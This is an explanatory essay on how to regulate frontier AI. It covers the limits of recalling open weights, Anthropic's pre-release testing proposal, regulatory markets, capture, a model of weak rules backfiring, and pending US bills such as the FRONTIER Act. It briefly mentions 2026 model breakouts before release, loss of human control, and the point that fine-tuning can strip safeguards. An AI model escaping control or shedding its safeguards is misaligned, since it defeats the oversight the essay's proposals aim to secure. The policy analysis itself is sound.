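The comparison with food regulation fails on recalls. When FDA orders a recall, some contaminated food stays in kitchens, but people eventually eat it, throw it away or let it spoil, and each package can harm only the few people who eat from it. A model's weights do not spoil, and they can be copied a million times at almost no cost. If the Commission orders a company to withdraw an open-weight model, the company can take down its own download page but cannot delete copies on other people's computers. A developer can shut off a closed model for everyone in minutes, which is a better recall than any food company can manage, provided nobody has stolen the weights. So nearly all of the protection for open-weight models has to come before release.

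### Testing before release

In June, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. He had earlier favoured it because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have imposed useless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic's Mythos model changed his mind by showing how much damage a frontier model could do to computer security.

Anthropic now wants a law that would require outside experts to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei compares this with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. He would limit this power to those four dangers and add protections against political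 favouritism.

Such a law would reach developers like DeepSeek and Mistral if they released models in the United States, whatever they thought of voluntary restraint. But a list of four dangers could miss one that nobody expected, as food law did in the ByHeart case, when nobody tested infant formula for botulism because nobody expected to find it there. A power over release would also not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. Anthropic's proposal does require companies to report incidents and protect their weights, and those duties would apply before release.

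Amodei leaves open whether a public agency or licensed private bodies should do the testing. The private version comes from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that officials lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into detailed rules, and that self-regulating industries do not answer to voters. In their scheme, a government sets a target outcome, such as a low accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies must buy supervision from one of these regulators. Because the regulators compete for clients, they have a reason to invent better methods of checking.

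Competition between regulators could also reproduce the problem at Peanut Corporation of America, which hired an auditor who rated its plant "SUPERIOR". Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to take licences away from lax regulators. That should work for bank fraud, where an official can count cases every month. It is much harder for rare disasters, because a lax regulator's clients could go years without causing one, like the careless firms in the 20-firm example. The government would have to judge the regulators by their methods, which requires some of the expertise it wanted them to provide. Hadfield and Clark do not expect the scheme to work in all circumstances.

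In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, also rejects self-regulation. He wants developers' decisions to serve the public interest. A law on catastrophic risk covers only part of that concern, since a developer could pass all four of Anthropic's tests and still make choices that mainly benefit its shareholders.

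### Objections to binding rules

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which is known as regulatory capture. Critics have some reason to suspect Anthropic of this, since it has supported three state laws and drafted its own federal proposal. A $20 million model test would cost a company with $50 billion in revenue 0.04% of that revenue, but would cost one with $500 million 4%. The thresholds partly address this concern by exempting most small companies, though not a start-up that is just large enough to compete.

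Regulatory capture can also make rules too lax. The FAA, which Amodei uses as a model for AI regulation, let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The agency relied on Boeing partly because Boeing had more engineers and knew its aircraft better. An AI regulator would face a wider gap in knowledge and pay, and many of its qualified candidates would have worked at the companies it supervised. The less independent its staff were, the less useful its power to block releases would be. Amodei wants to limit that power because it could also become a political weapon.

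The objection about knowledge also applies to timing. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to control while its effects are hard to foresee, and hard to control once they are clear. He thinks the risks are now definite enough to regulate. His opponents can reply that any test written in 2026 may be out of date within a year. Lawmakers faced a similar problem with food safety, and rather than list every hazard in a statute, they required firms to analyse their own. The EU's duty to assess systemic risks works in roughly the same way.

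The White House's main objection to AI safety laws is competition with China. The strength of that objection depends on what a law delays. If testing delays every American release by two weeks but companies keep training, American models stay two weeks behind where they would have been. If companies must finish testing a model before using it to help build the next one, they lose another two weeks with every generation. Anthropic's tests before release are closer to the first case, and Amodei's later proposal for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days is the second.

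### When a weak rule lowers safety

Even a rule that every company obeys can leave products less safe than no rule would. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. The builder brings the system to a safety level β₀, the adapter raises it to β₁, and they share revenue that grows with the final level. In the simplest version their profits are:

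- Builder: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Adapter: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here δ is the builder's share, r is the revenue for each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of adding safety. A regulator can set a minimum for β₀, β₁ or both. The builder moves first.

Suppose r is 2, the companies split revenue equally, and both cost figures are 1.

| Rule | Builder's safety level | Final safety level | Builder's profit | Adapter's profit |
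|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Adapter must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Builder must reach 0.6, adapter 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.5 units of safety, because adding more would cost it more than it earned. If the law requires the adapter to reach 0.8, the builder can add nothing and leave the adapter to meet the requirement. The builder then earns slightly more and the adapter still earns enough to stay in business, but the product is less safe than before. Rules on both companies prevent this, and both earn more than they would without a rule because each can rely on the other to do its share. Laufer and colleagues found that a rule on the adapter alone can backfire in a wide range of settings, provided that without a rule the builder would invest something in safety and the adapter would make a profit.

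The model assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, that nobody breaks the rules, and that an adapter can add safety but not remove it. The last assumption is wrong for open-weight AI models, since fine-tuning can remove safeguards. The model also leaves out harm to outsiders and has only one builder, so no careless rival can undercut a careful one. It is best read as a warning about which companies to regulate. The four AI laws mostly put their duties on the builder, so they avoid the case in which regulation backfires. The EU will also regulate high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit, from December 2027.

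### The bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal law on frontier AI safety. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It went to two committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

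The bill uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California but goes further than the state laws by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", much as Hadfield and Clark proposed. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the organization could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce if it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An auditor who found a plant as bad as Peanut Corporation of America's had no such duty to alert the government.

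The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The power over internal use matters because the 2026 breakouts happened before release. PolicyRisk puts the civil penalty for defying such an order at up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison. The bill would add the personal liability that existing AI laws lack. But the emergency power applies only to a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, so it would not have covered the sexual images that Grok made.

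The main dispute is about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the California and New York laws. States could still regulate the companies that deploy AI. If Congress paired this clause with weak duties for developers, states could strengthen the rules only for companies that adapt the developers' AI. Laufer and colleagues' model suggests that this could backfire.

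Technology companies want one national standard. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. CCIA's stronger argument is that conflicting state laws hurt small businesses most.

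Opponents of preemption worry that Congress will block state rules and then fail to keep the federal ones up to date. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that an earlier House draft would have overridden state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Utah Republican Doug Fiefia said in December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Fiefia's bill, which had thresholds like California's, died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

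On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, so the bill may lose its Republican sponsor.

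The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. That could work for a closed model but, like a recall, would not reach weights that people have already downloaded. Two other bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of AI hacking sue the companies responsible.

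Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican senators. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.
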